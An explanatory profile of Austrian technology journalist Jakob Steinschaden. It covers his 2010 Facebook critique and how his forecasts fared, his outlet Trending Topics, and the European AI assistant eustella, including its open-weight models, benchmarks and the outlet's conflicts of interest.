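# Jakob Steinschaden: Austrian technology journalist and co-founder of Trending Topics

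## Who is Jakob Steinschaden, and what do the books on Facebook and the internet argue?

Jakob Steinschaden is an Austrian technology journalist. He and Bastian Kellhofer founded Trending Topics, a Vienna online outlet covering startups, technology and AI. He also co-founded newsrooms.ai, the Vienna AI company that has owned the outlet since 2025. Readers interested in AI are most likely to see his name on Trending Topics articles or in news about eustella, an AI assistant that newsrooms.ai launched in 2026 and markets as a European alternative to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before these ventures, he wrote two books about the internet, the first a critique of Facebook.

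Trending Topics' 2024 media kit sums up Steinschaden's earlier career as "Former Chief Editor at ORF, Kurier & Horizont". ORF is Austria's public broadcaster, Kurier is a national daily newspaper, and Horizont is a trade paper for the advertising and media business. "Chief Editor" is probably a loose translation, because the English word "editor" can mean either a *Redakteur* (a staff journalist) or a *Chefredakteur* (the person in charge of the newsroom). It would be remarkable for him to have headed all three newsrooms, and The Berliner's *Data monster*, a 2010 interview about the Facebook book, introduces him simply as an Austrian journalist. It's safer to assume that he worked as an editor at each of them.

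### "Phänomen Facebook"

The Vienna publisher Ueberreuter published "Phänomen Facebook" ("The Facebook Phenomenon") in 2010, when the network had about 500 million users, some 10 million of them in Germany. Privacy was already a political issue in Germany. That spring the consumer protection minister, Ilse Aigner, had announced that she was deleting her account in protest at Facebook's privacy policies.

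Steinschaden's main complaint, he told The Berliner, was that people reveal a lot about themselves more or less without noticing, and that Facebook makes big business out of this information. It includes their education, political and religious views, friendships and opinions about brands. Advertisers can use it to tailor ads to very narrow groups. He gave the example of students who discussed a trip to Finland on Facebook and then started seeing ads for the airline Finnair.

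The interviewer objected that Gmail does the same thing. Steinschaden answered that Google matched its ads to keywords, while Facebook used personal data and preferences, such as where someone's relatives live or how much they earn. The distinction is real, but the Finland story is an awkward example of it, because ads that follow a conversation about a trip look a lot like keyword matching.

A second objection was that users know a free service has to earn money somehow. Steinschaden doubted that most people understood what happened to their information. They might notice a banner, he said, but nobody reads the terms and conditions, least of all a teenager. His complaint would lose much of its force if users knowingly traded their data for a free service. In the interview he offers only his own impression of what users understand, without a survey or other evidence.

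Two new features in 2010 made the worry more concrete. One, called Facebook Personalization in the interview, passed data to outside websites. When a logged-in user visited Pandora Radio, Yelp or Microsoft Docs, the site automatically received the user's demographic details and list of friends. Yelp, for instance, could then immediately show which restaurants those friends recommended.

The other was Facebook Places, which let people publish their location from a smartphone. It had launched in the United States, Britain and Japan but not yet in Germany. Steinschaden said that all 1.8 billion internet users could see a location published this way, though by default Facebook showed it only to friends. He was most troubled that users could publish where *other* people were. Someone who ran into three Facebook contacts at a club could post that they were there, and contacts who had given permission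 once did not have to be asked again. The usual defence, that people choose what they share, is much weaker here because they agree once, in general, and somebody else decides each time after that. Steinschaden called the service more or less a "virtual time clock" and thought Facebook knew it was "playing with fire" in a country as sensitive about privacy as Germany.

The book also covers how social media affect their users, including the case of Megan Meier, who killed herself after cyberbullying. In the interview, Steinschaden added that the share of people in Western societies who behave narcissistically rose from about 15 percent in 1982 to 25 percent in 2006, a claim he credited to the psychologists Jean Twenge and Keith Campbell. He connected this rise with posting more photos and updates, and with the social pressure to collect friends and "Likes".

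This is the weakest part of his case. Twenge and Campbell drew their figures from American college students, who don't represent Western societies well. Facebook can also hardly have caused the rise, because it started in 2004 and opened to the general public only in September 2006, when the rise was already over. At most, the figures would suggest that Facebook's users were already inclined to use it in this way.

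His argument about dependence has held up better. He described Facebook as an "internet within the internet" because some companies had given up their own websites for a Facebook page, and users could get their messages, news links and event listings without leaving. He objected that one company owned Facebook, whereas email was an open system with many providers. He also argued that people who got everything through Facebook mostly met others who shared their interests and opinions, the opposite of the diversity that the internet had seemed to promise fifteen years earlier.

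He offered modest remedies. He thought it was good that German politicians were taking up the issue, and he wanted schools to teach the internet as a subject. Teaching would help with the part of the problem that comes from ignorance, but it would do little for the person in the club, whose friends may be careless even if that person understands Facebook Places.

### How the 2010 forecasts turned out

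Steinschaden also made several predictions in the interview, and they are specific enough to check.

Steinschaden's most clearly mistaken prediction was about how Facebook would make money. He did not believe it could survive on advertising alone, and he expected it to earn more from Facebook Credits, a virtual currency that people then used to buy virtual goods. He thought Facebook and outside developers would eventually sell all kinds of online services for Credits. Facebook announced in 2012 that it would drop Credits and finished doing so in 2013. Its advertising business kept growing, and in 2024 advertising brought in more than $160 billion of the roughly $164 billion in revenue at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

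The forecast was more reasonable than it now looks. The Berliner put Facebook's estimated revenue for 2010 at $1.1 billion, or a little over two dollars per user. (The real figure, which Facebook disclosed when it prepared to go public, was nearly $2 billion.) Steinschaden had also noticed that hardly anyone in the German-speaking countries paid attention to the ads, because they sat on the right-hand side of the page while users looked at the news feed in the middle. He didn't foresee how easily Facebook could fix this by putting ads in the feed itself, which it did from 2012.

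This is in some tension with his main complaint, because he held both that Facebook's targeting was alarmingly precise and that its ads did not work very well. Both could be true if the ads were well aimed but badly placed. But then the obvious next step was to place them better, and his own account of the data gave good reason to expect that advertising would be profitable.

He also predicted that Facebook would become more important than email if it reached a billion users. Facebook reached a billion in October 2012, but I think the prediction was less than half right. "More important" is vague enough to leave room for argument, and much private conversation did move from email to messaging apps, including Facebook's Messenger and WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014. But people still need an email address to open accounts almost everywhere, and businesses still write to each other by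 email.

Steinschaden correctly expected Diaspora, an open-source social network, to remain something for insiders and bloggers. A group of programmers in New York was about to launch it, and some people hoped it would compete with Facebook. The founders handed the project over to volunteers in 2012. Steinschaden also suggested, more tentatively, that Facebook might become boring in a few years because everybody was on it, and that something like Diaspora might then look more attractive. Many younger users did drift away from Facebook, but mostly to Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, which are commercial platforms as closed as Facebook. Facebook had owned Instagram since 2012.

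He was more careful about Facebook Places, saying only that people might tire of it once they saw that they could become its victims. Facebook dropped Places as a separate feature in 2011 but still let users add a location to their posts, the practice he had objected to.

### "Digitaler Frühling"

Steinschaden's second book, "Digitaler Frühling", came out in 2012. The Trending Topics media kit translates the title as "Digital Spring".

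## What is Trending Topics, and how does Steinschaden cover AI there?

Steinschaden and Bastian Kellhofer started Trending Topics around 2015, a few years after "Digitaler Frühling" came out. According to reports on its sale in 2025, it had operated for ten years. Both founders were journalists, but Kellhofer had also founded and run a content agency, Feuereifer. He had managed the relaunch of the business magazine Cash Flow and had five years of editorial experience at the News publishing group. An undated profile, *Bastian Kellhofer*, lists his main tasks at Trending Topics as building up the company and increasing its revenue.

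Trending Topics' 2024 media kit lists Steinschaden as founder, CEO and editor-in-chief, so he both decided what to publish and was responsible for the company's income. Combining these jobs is common at small outlets, though large newspapers usually separate them. When newsrooms.ai bought Trending Topics in 2025, both founders stayed on and held shares in the buyer. They were to play central roles in product development and strategy, according to EU-Startups' *Startup-focused publication Trending Topics acquired by Vienna-based AI company newsrooms.ai* (2025).

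ECN's *Trending Topics*, an undated description in the outlet's own words, lists a German-language news site, an English edition read mainly in Central and Eastern Europe, a second site called Tech & Nature, a daily podcast, videos, magazines and events.

### Money and readers

In 2024, Trending Topics offered much of its advertising alongside its journalism or in the same format. A company could pay €3,000 or more to have the outlet produce and publish a sponsored story, or €4,000 for a whole podcast episode. The outlet also sold banner ads and earned money from events and print magazines.

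A sponsored story is harder to overlook than the Facebook ads of 2010 because people read it like any other article. It also doesn't require the kind of personal data that Steinschaden had criticised Facebook for collecting. But readers may mistake it for independent reporting, so Austrian media law requires publishers to label paid articles unless it is already obvious that they are paid for.

Labeling sponsored stories doesn't prevent bias in the unpaid articles, though. Trending Topics reports on startups and technology companies, which are also the obvious customers for sponsored stories. An editor-in-chief who is also the CEO has a financial reason to stay on good terms with them. This doesn't show that the outlet covered any company too favorably, but it is a reason for caution when an article about a young company is very enthusiastic.

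Trending Topics claimed up to 450,000 readers a month in its media kit. That is a lot for a specialist outlet in a country of about nine million people, even allowing for readers in Germany and Switzerland. But the kit was written to sell advertising, and "up to" suggests a very good month more than a typical one.

Claims about the outlet's standing also need care. Tech.eu's *Newsrooms.ai acquires Austrian tech media platform Trending Topics* (2025) called it "the leading Austrian tech media platform", but Tech.eu and EU-Startups described the buyer's plans in an identical sentence, so both probably worked from the same press release. Trending Topics also has a serious competitor in Brutkasten, another Vienna outlet that covers startups.

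### How AI became a main subject

AI was not always prominent in how Trending Topics described itself. The profile of Kellhofer lists startups, mobility and blockchains as the outlet's main subjects, and the description on ECN's page lists startups, crypto, sustainability and mobility. Both allow for other innovation topics, so the outlet may well have been writing about AI by then.

By 2024, AI was one of many themes on Trending Topics. In 2026, the site has a channel called "AI & Robots" and lists AI first in describing its coverage. Some of this shift would probably have happened under any owner, because a startup outlet has to cover the companies being founded and funded, and more and more of these were AI companies. But the sale also pushed the site toward AI. EU-Startups reported that Trending Topics would focus increasingly on AI under newsrooms.ai, which sells AI software for producing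 articles.

The new owner also wanted AI to help make the articles. Trending Topics would reportedly become one of the first media brands in the world to be "co-produced with AI at its core". This could mean that journalists use AI to find and translate material, or that AI drafts whole articles for them to check. If AI drafts the articles, Steinschaden's byline is weaker evidence that the wording, or even the judgement, is his.

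### The podcast with Clemens Wasner

It is easier to tell who said what in the podcast "Wasner + Steinschaden", where Steinschaden discusses AI with Clemens Wasner, who co-founded the Vienna AI company enliteAI and AI Austria, an association that promotes AI in the country. Wasner's experience in the industry is useful in a co-host, but both men are likely to do better if Austrian companies buy more AI. Steinschaden's company in particular stands to gain if Europeans decide they depend too much on American products.

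The podcast's 28th episode came out in October 2026. Its advertised subjects were Europe, the stock market listing of Anthropic (the American company behind the Claude models), and Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips that AI runs on. These subjects mainly concern business and economic power, and AI safety was not among them.

The hosts discussed Anthropic's listing before its shares began trading in November. Euronews' *Anthropic mit Rekord-Börsengang, Nvidia rutscht in längste Verlustserie seit 2008* (2026) called it a record listing. By then Nvidia was in its longest losing streak since 2008.

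## How did Steinschaden come to co-found AI companies?

Steinschaden got into the AI business through Newsrooms.AI, a writing tool for journalists that began inside Trending Topics. FFG's *Newsrooms.AI* (2025), an entry in the project database of Austria's research funding agency, lists Trending Topics GmbH as the project partner and dates the project from November 2023 to November 2024. The outlet therefore had its own AI product more than a year and a half before an AI company bought it.

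### A writing tool for newsrooms

The tool relied on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write and answer questions. Trending Topics used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral because some were better with technical information and others wrote more creatively.

Customers mainly paid to have these models adapted to their own publication. The team loaded the customer's archive into the system as examples of its house style, then held a workshop to settle the prompts, the instructions that the model follows. A journalist could then put in a press release and get back an article in that style. The tool also shortened and translated texts and transcribed recordings. In 2024 it cost €600 per user a month, many times the price of a ChatGPT subscription, which only makes sense for organisations that publish a lot.

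The "original content" promised in the project description can only be original in its wording, because an article made from a press release contains the facts that the company chose to release, however well the tool imitates the newspaper. Journalists could use the time they save to publish more press releases, or to call someone and check those facts. The team did say that it wanted to free them for more important work.

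Another feature, the Startup Interviewer, let startups submit interviews by answering a chatbot's questions. The project's final summary calls it a notable success. It must have saved a startup outlet a lot of work, but a chatbot is less likely than a reporter who knows the business to press a founder who dodges a question.

### The company buys the outlet

Accounts differ on how the tool became a company. Silicon Canals reported in 2025 that newsrooms.ai developed inside Trending Topics, became independent in 2024, formed its own team of developers and received an investment from Hermann Futter. Futter heads the Compass Group, an Austrian supplier of business data unrelated to the British caterer of the same name. But according to Tech.eu's *Austrian startup newsrooms raises €750K to transform AI-driven content creation*, the company started within Futter's group and passed to the founding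 team after a successful first phase.

FFG's entry supports the first account regarding the software. It doesn't rule out that Futter's group set up the company that later sold it, in which case both accounts are roughly right.

In June 2025, newsrooms.ai bought Trending Topics for an undisclosed price. Steinschaden called having both under one roof "a killer combination". The deal makes commercial sense because a company that sells writing software can use a newsroom to test and demonstrate it. Test customers were already producing more than 1,000 articles a month with the software. Newsrooms.ai was also selling "generative engine optimisation", writing online texts so that chatbots and AI search engines are more likely to pick them up.

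It seems fair to call Steinschaden a co-founder of newsrooms.ai, though it isn't obvious. Tech.eu names three other people as the founding team and adds that he and Kellhofer have belonged to it since the acquisition, which is an unusual time to become a founder. But the product came out of their outlet, and *Ein Wiener Start-up als Alternative zu ChatGPT & Co* (Steininger, 2026) describes both men as founders without qualification.

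None of these reports describes Steinschaden as the company's chief executive. Erek Stoisser, who had worked in PR and advertising, was CEO at the time of the sale and still held the job in October 2025, when newsrooms.ai raised €750,000 and Matteo Rosoli was chief technology officer. By June 2026 Rosoli was CEO. Steininger's list of eustella's four founders omits Stoisser but includes Steinschaden as the "media and AI specialist" and Kellhofer as publishing manager.

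The October round brought in Hansi Hansmann, one of Austria's best-known startup investors. Stoisser spoke of transforming journalism sustainably, while Hansmann said more bluntly that one person would in future be able to produce all of a publishing house's content. Investors can reasonably find that exciting, but it is a bleak prospect for most people who now work in publishing houses.

### From newsrooms to the general public

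In March 2026 the company opened a waiting list for eustella, which is meant for the general public. Its main selling point, apart from being European, is AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of just answering questions. Rosoli told Steininger that OpenClaw, an agent project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, had strongly inspired the team. The Recursive's *With 90% of European AI Users on US Platforms* lists managing a calendar and analysing the user's finances among the agents' uses.

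More than 2,000 people joined a closed beta in April, and about 5,000 had signed up by the public launch on 25 June. The basic version is free, and subscriptions start at €5.99 a month. newsrooms.ai would need about a hundred of the cheapest subscriptions to match what it charged for a single user of its newsroom tool in 2024.

Dax (2026) reported in *Wiener Start-up macht ChatGPT mit KI-App Konkurrenz* that Rosoli wanted at least half a million users by the end of 2026 and preferably a million. By 21 October eustella had more than 22,000, according to the APA-OTS press release *Vier Monate nach dem Launch im AI:AT Coworking Hub* (2026). That was more than four times the number at launch, but less than a twentieth of the lower target with ten weeks to go. Even if all 22,000 had the cheapest subscription, they would bring in only about €130,000 a month, and many of them presumably pay nothing.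 In June the project relied on the cash flow of newsrooms.ai.

The product seems decent. A reviewer tried the beta in June for Notebookcheck's *I tested Eustella* and found it slower than ChatGPT and its main rivals but good enough for everyday use. It planned a session of a tabletop role-playing game better than another chatbot had, and it wrote two small programs that worked the first time. Errors appeared as the programs grew, but eustella could fix them. It couldn't create documents for download, and after some heavy use the reviewer hit the free limit and had to wait about two days. The company said in October that an improvement in late August had allowed eight times as much use for the same price.

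The company promises not to build profiles of its users or train AI models on their data. That fits Steinschaden's old complaint about Facebook, and subscriptions give the company less reason to break the promise than advertising would. But an assistant that manages people's calendars and looks through their finances can learn things about them that Facebook could only guess at in 2010. Users have to trust the company a great deal, even if they have better reasons to trust it than they had with Facebook.

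### Does control make up for foreign models?

Eustella runs on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that others can run the models on their own servers. Few of these models are European. At launch, Eustella used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for demanding reasoning, Google's Gemma for simple questions, and OpenAI's open-weight model for text-heavy tasks. The European models were Mistral's, which Notebookcheck considered particularly good for European languages, and the German image generator Flux.

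This looks awkward for a product that promises Europe digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology and data it depends on. The company argues that sovereignty doesn't require Europe to make everything itself. In The Recursive's account of the argument, Airbus and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, buy parts from all over the world but keep control of the core design, the data and how the parts fit together. Similarly, a European company can run a foreign open-weight model on European servers and modify it. With a closed American model, customers send their data to the provider and accept whatever it decides. The company argues that Europe would remain dependent on a few American corporations if it refused foreign open-weight models before it had enough good ones of its own.

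The argument is at its best on the risk of losing access. Dax reported that in June 2026 the US government had made Anthropic block users outside the United States from its best models. Nobody can do that to a model that is already sitting on a server in Germany. The data can also stay there. Eustella rents its servers from Ionos, a German company, and says that all processing takes place in the EU. (By the same reasoning, the company's first product gave its customers little sovereignty, since it drew on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.)

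The comparison with Airbus is imperfect because Airbus designs its aircraft, whereas newsrooms.ai adapts a finished model, more like an airline that buys planes and refits the cabins. The airline owns its planes but depends on the manufacturer for the next generation. Similarly, Alibaba could stop publishing Qwen's parameters at any time. Eustella would keep the version it has, which would be fine for a while but become increasingly out of date.

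Rosoli told Dax that eustella was only a "first step" towards sovereignty. He said the aim was to use European models, but Europe did not yet have any as large and powerful.

For version 1.5, released on 20 October, the team in Vienna did more of the work itself. It took Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, and trained it further with its own data and methods. By the company's own measurements, this improved the model on all 14 benchmarks (standard performance tests) it tried, by five points on average. The base model is still Chinese, although the team could have started from one of Mistral's open-weight models, some of which it was already running. Whatever its reasons, the team did not treat a European origin as essential.

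### Training out the Chinese influence

The company says on its website that what matters is who controls a model, not where its developers trained it. But News.at's *Eustella* (2026) reported that, in announcing version 1.5, the company acknowledged that the most powerful open-weight models come mostly from China and carry Chinese influence. The company said further training had cut the share of answers repeating the Chinese government's narrative from 30.4 percent to 1.9 percent.

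That is the best evidence for the company's position, because customers of a closed model can't retrain it to the same extent. It is also good evidence that a model's origin matters, since otherwise there would have been nothing to remove. The percentages depend heavily on the questions. Questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square will produce a much higher figure than questions about holidays in Paris, and a model can learn to answer the expected questions well while keeping its slant on others. Eustella had been using earlier versions of Qwen since the beta, so users may well have received some slanted answers in the months before the correction.

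The company also stresses that outsiders can inspect open-weight models, which is true in a limited sense. Anyone can download the model's 27 billion weights, but nobody can identify a political opinion by reading them. In practice, people inspect a model mostly by asking it many questions, which they can also do with a closed model. The larger advantage of open weights is that a team can change the behavior it finds.

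### How good are open-weight models?

A week after version 1.5 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The Chinese company Moonshot ranked highest among open-weight developers with 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it had not yet released the model's parameters, so nobody in Vienna could use them. Among the models people could download, two other Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored highest, with 32 each. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36.

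Artificial Analysis didn't give a score for Qwen 3.8 in its announcement, but a model with 27 billion parameters is unlikely to beat the leaders. This makes it hard to accept Rosoli's October statement that a European team with open models could reach the top worldwide.

In the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, and now it was 12 behind, counting Kimi in the same way. The gap had grown because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because the open models had become worse. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60 percent of the index. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so private ones are usually a better guide. The new tests may instead cover more of what open-weight models are bad at. In either case, a customer can't learn much about how eustella compares with Claude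 from five extra points on 14 common benchmarks.

The gap was especially large on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests whether agents can carry out scientific research on a computer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent of the tasks, while the best downloadable model completed 13 percent. That should worry a company that wants to sell agents, although its customers are more likely to ask for travel plans than scientific research.

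Comparing eustella with the top of the table is a little unfair. Opus 5.5 scored 58 points only at its highest setting, which costs about $10 per task, so a €5.99 monthly subscription wouldn't cover much use of it. At its lowest setting it scored 35. A European user with ordinary questions may therefore give up fairly little by choosing an open-weight model. A company that wants an agent to do difficult work gives up much more, and has to decide how much protection against being cut off is worth.

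### Reporting on AI for an AI company

Trending Topics is badly placed to help its readers with that decision. It reports on OpenAI and Anthropic while its owner sells a competitor to ChatGPT and Claude, and the outlet's founders hold shares in that owner.

For example, on 28 October 2026, the day after Artificial Analysis published the new index, the site's front page carried a news item about the index, in which open-weight models had done poorly. The same page carried a post, labelled "Sponsored", that praised the performance of eustella's open-weight technology.

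The editors deserve credit for running the first item, which can't have been welcome to a company that had just released an open-weight product. The "Sponsored" label on the second was better than nothing, but it was the wrong one, because most readers take it to mean that an outside company paid for the space. They would learn that the post was advertising, but not that the advertised product belonged to the site's owner. German-language media often mark news about themselves "In eigener Sache" (roughly, "on our own behalf"). Trending Topics uses that label too, and it would have suited this post much better.

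Ordinary articles are a harder problem. When the US government cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models, it was important news and also very good publicity for eustella. An editor with shares in newsrooms.ai could give such a story a lot of space for either reason, and might not be sure himself which. A sentence disclosing the ownership under every article on rival AI products or digital sovereignty would at least let readers allow for possible bias.

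The conflict extends beyond AI. Bitpanda, the Vienna cryptocurrency company, and the price comparison site Geizhals both supply data to eustella, which makes them business partners of an outlet that covers technology companies. In April 2026 Trending Topics and newsrooms.ai moved together into the coworking hub of AI Factory Austria, according to Invest in Austria's *AI Factory Austria AI:AT strengthens Austria's AI ecosystem* (2026). The AI Factory is a publicly funded programme to promote AI, and its communications office was the press contact for eustella's October announcement. Hansmann has also invested in dozens of startups. Any startup outlet in a city the size of Vienna will know many of the people it writes about, but Trending Topics may also share an investor with them. Readers of a routine article about a funding round would have no reason to suspect this.
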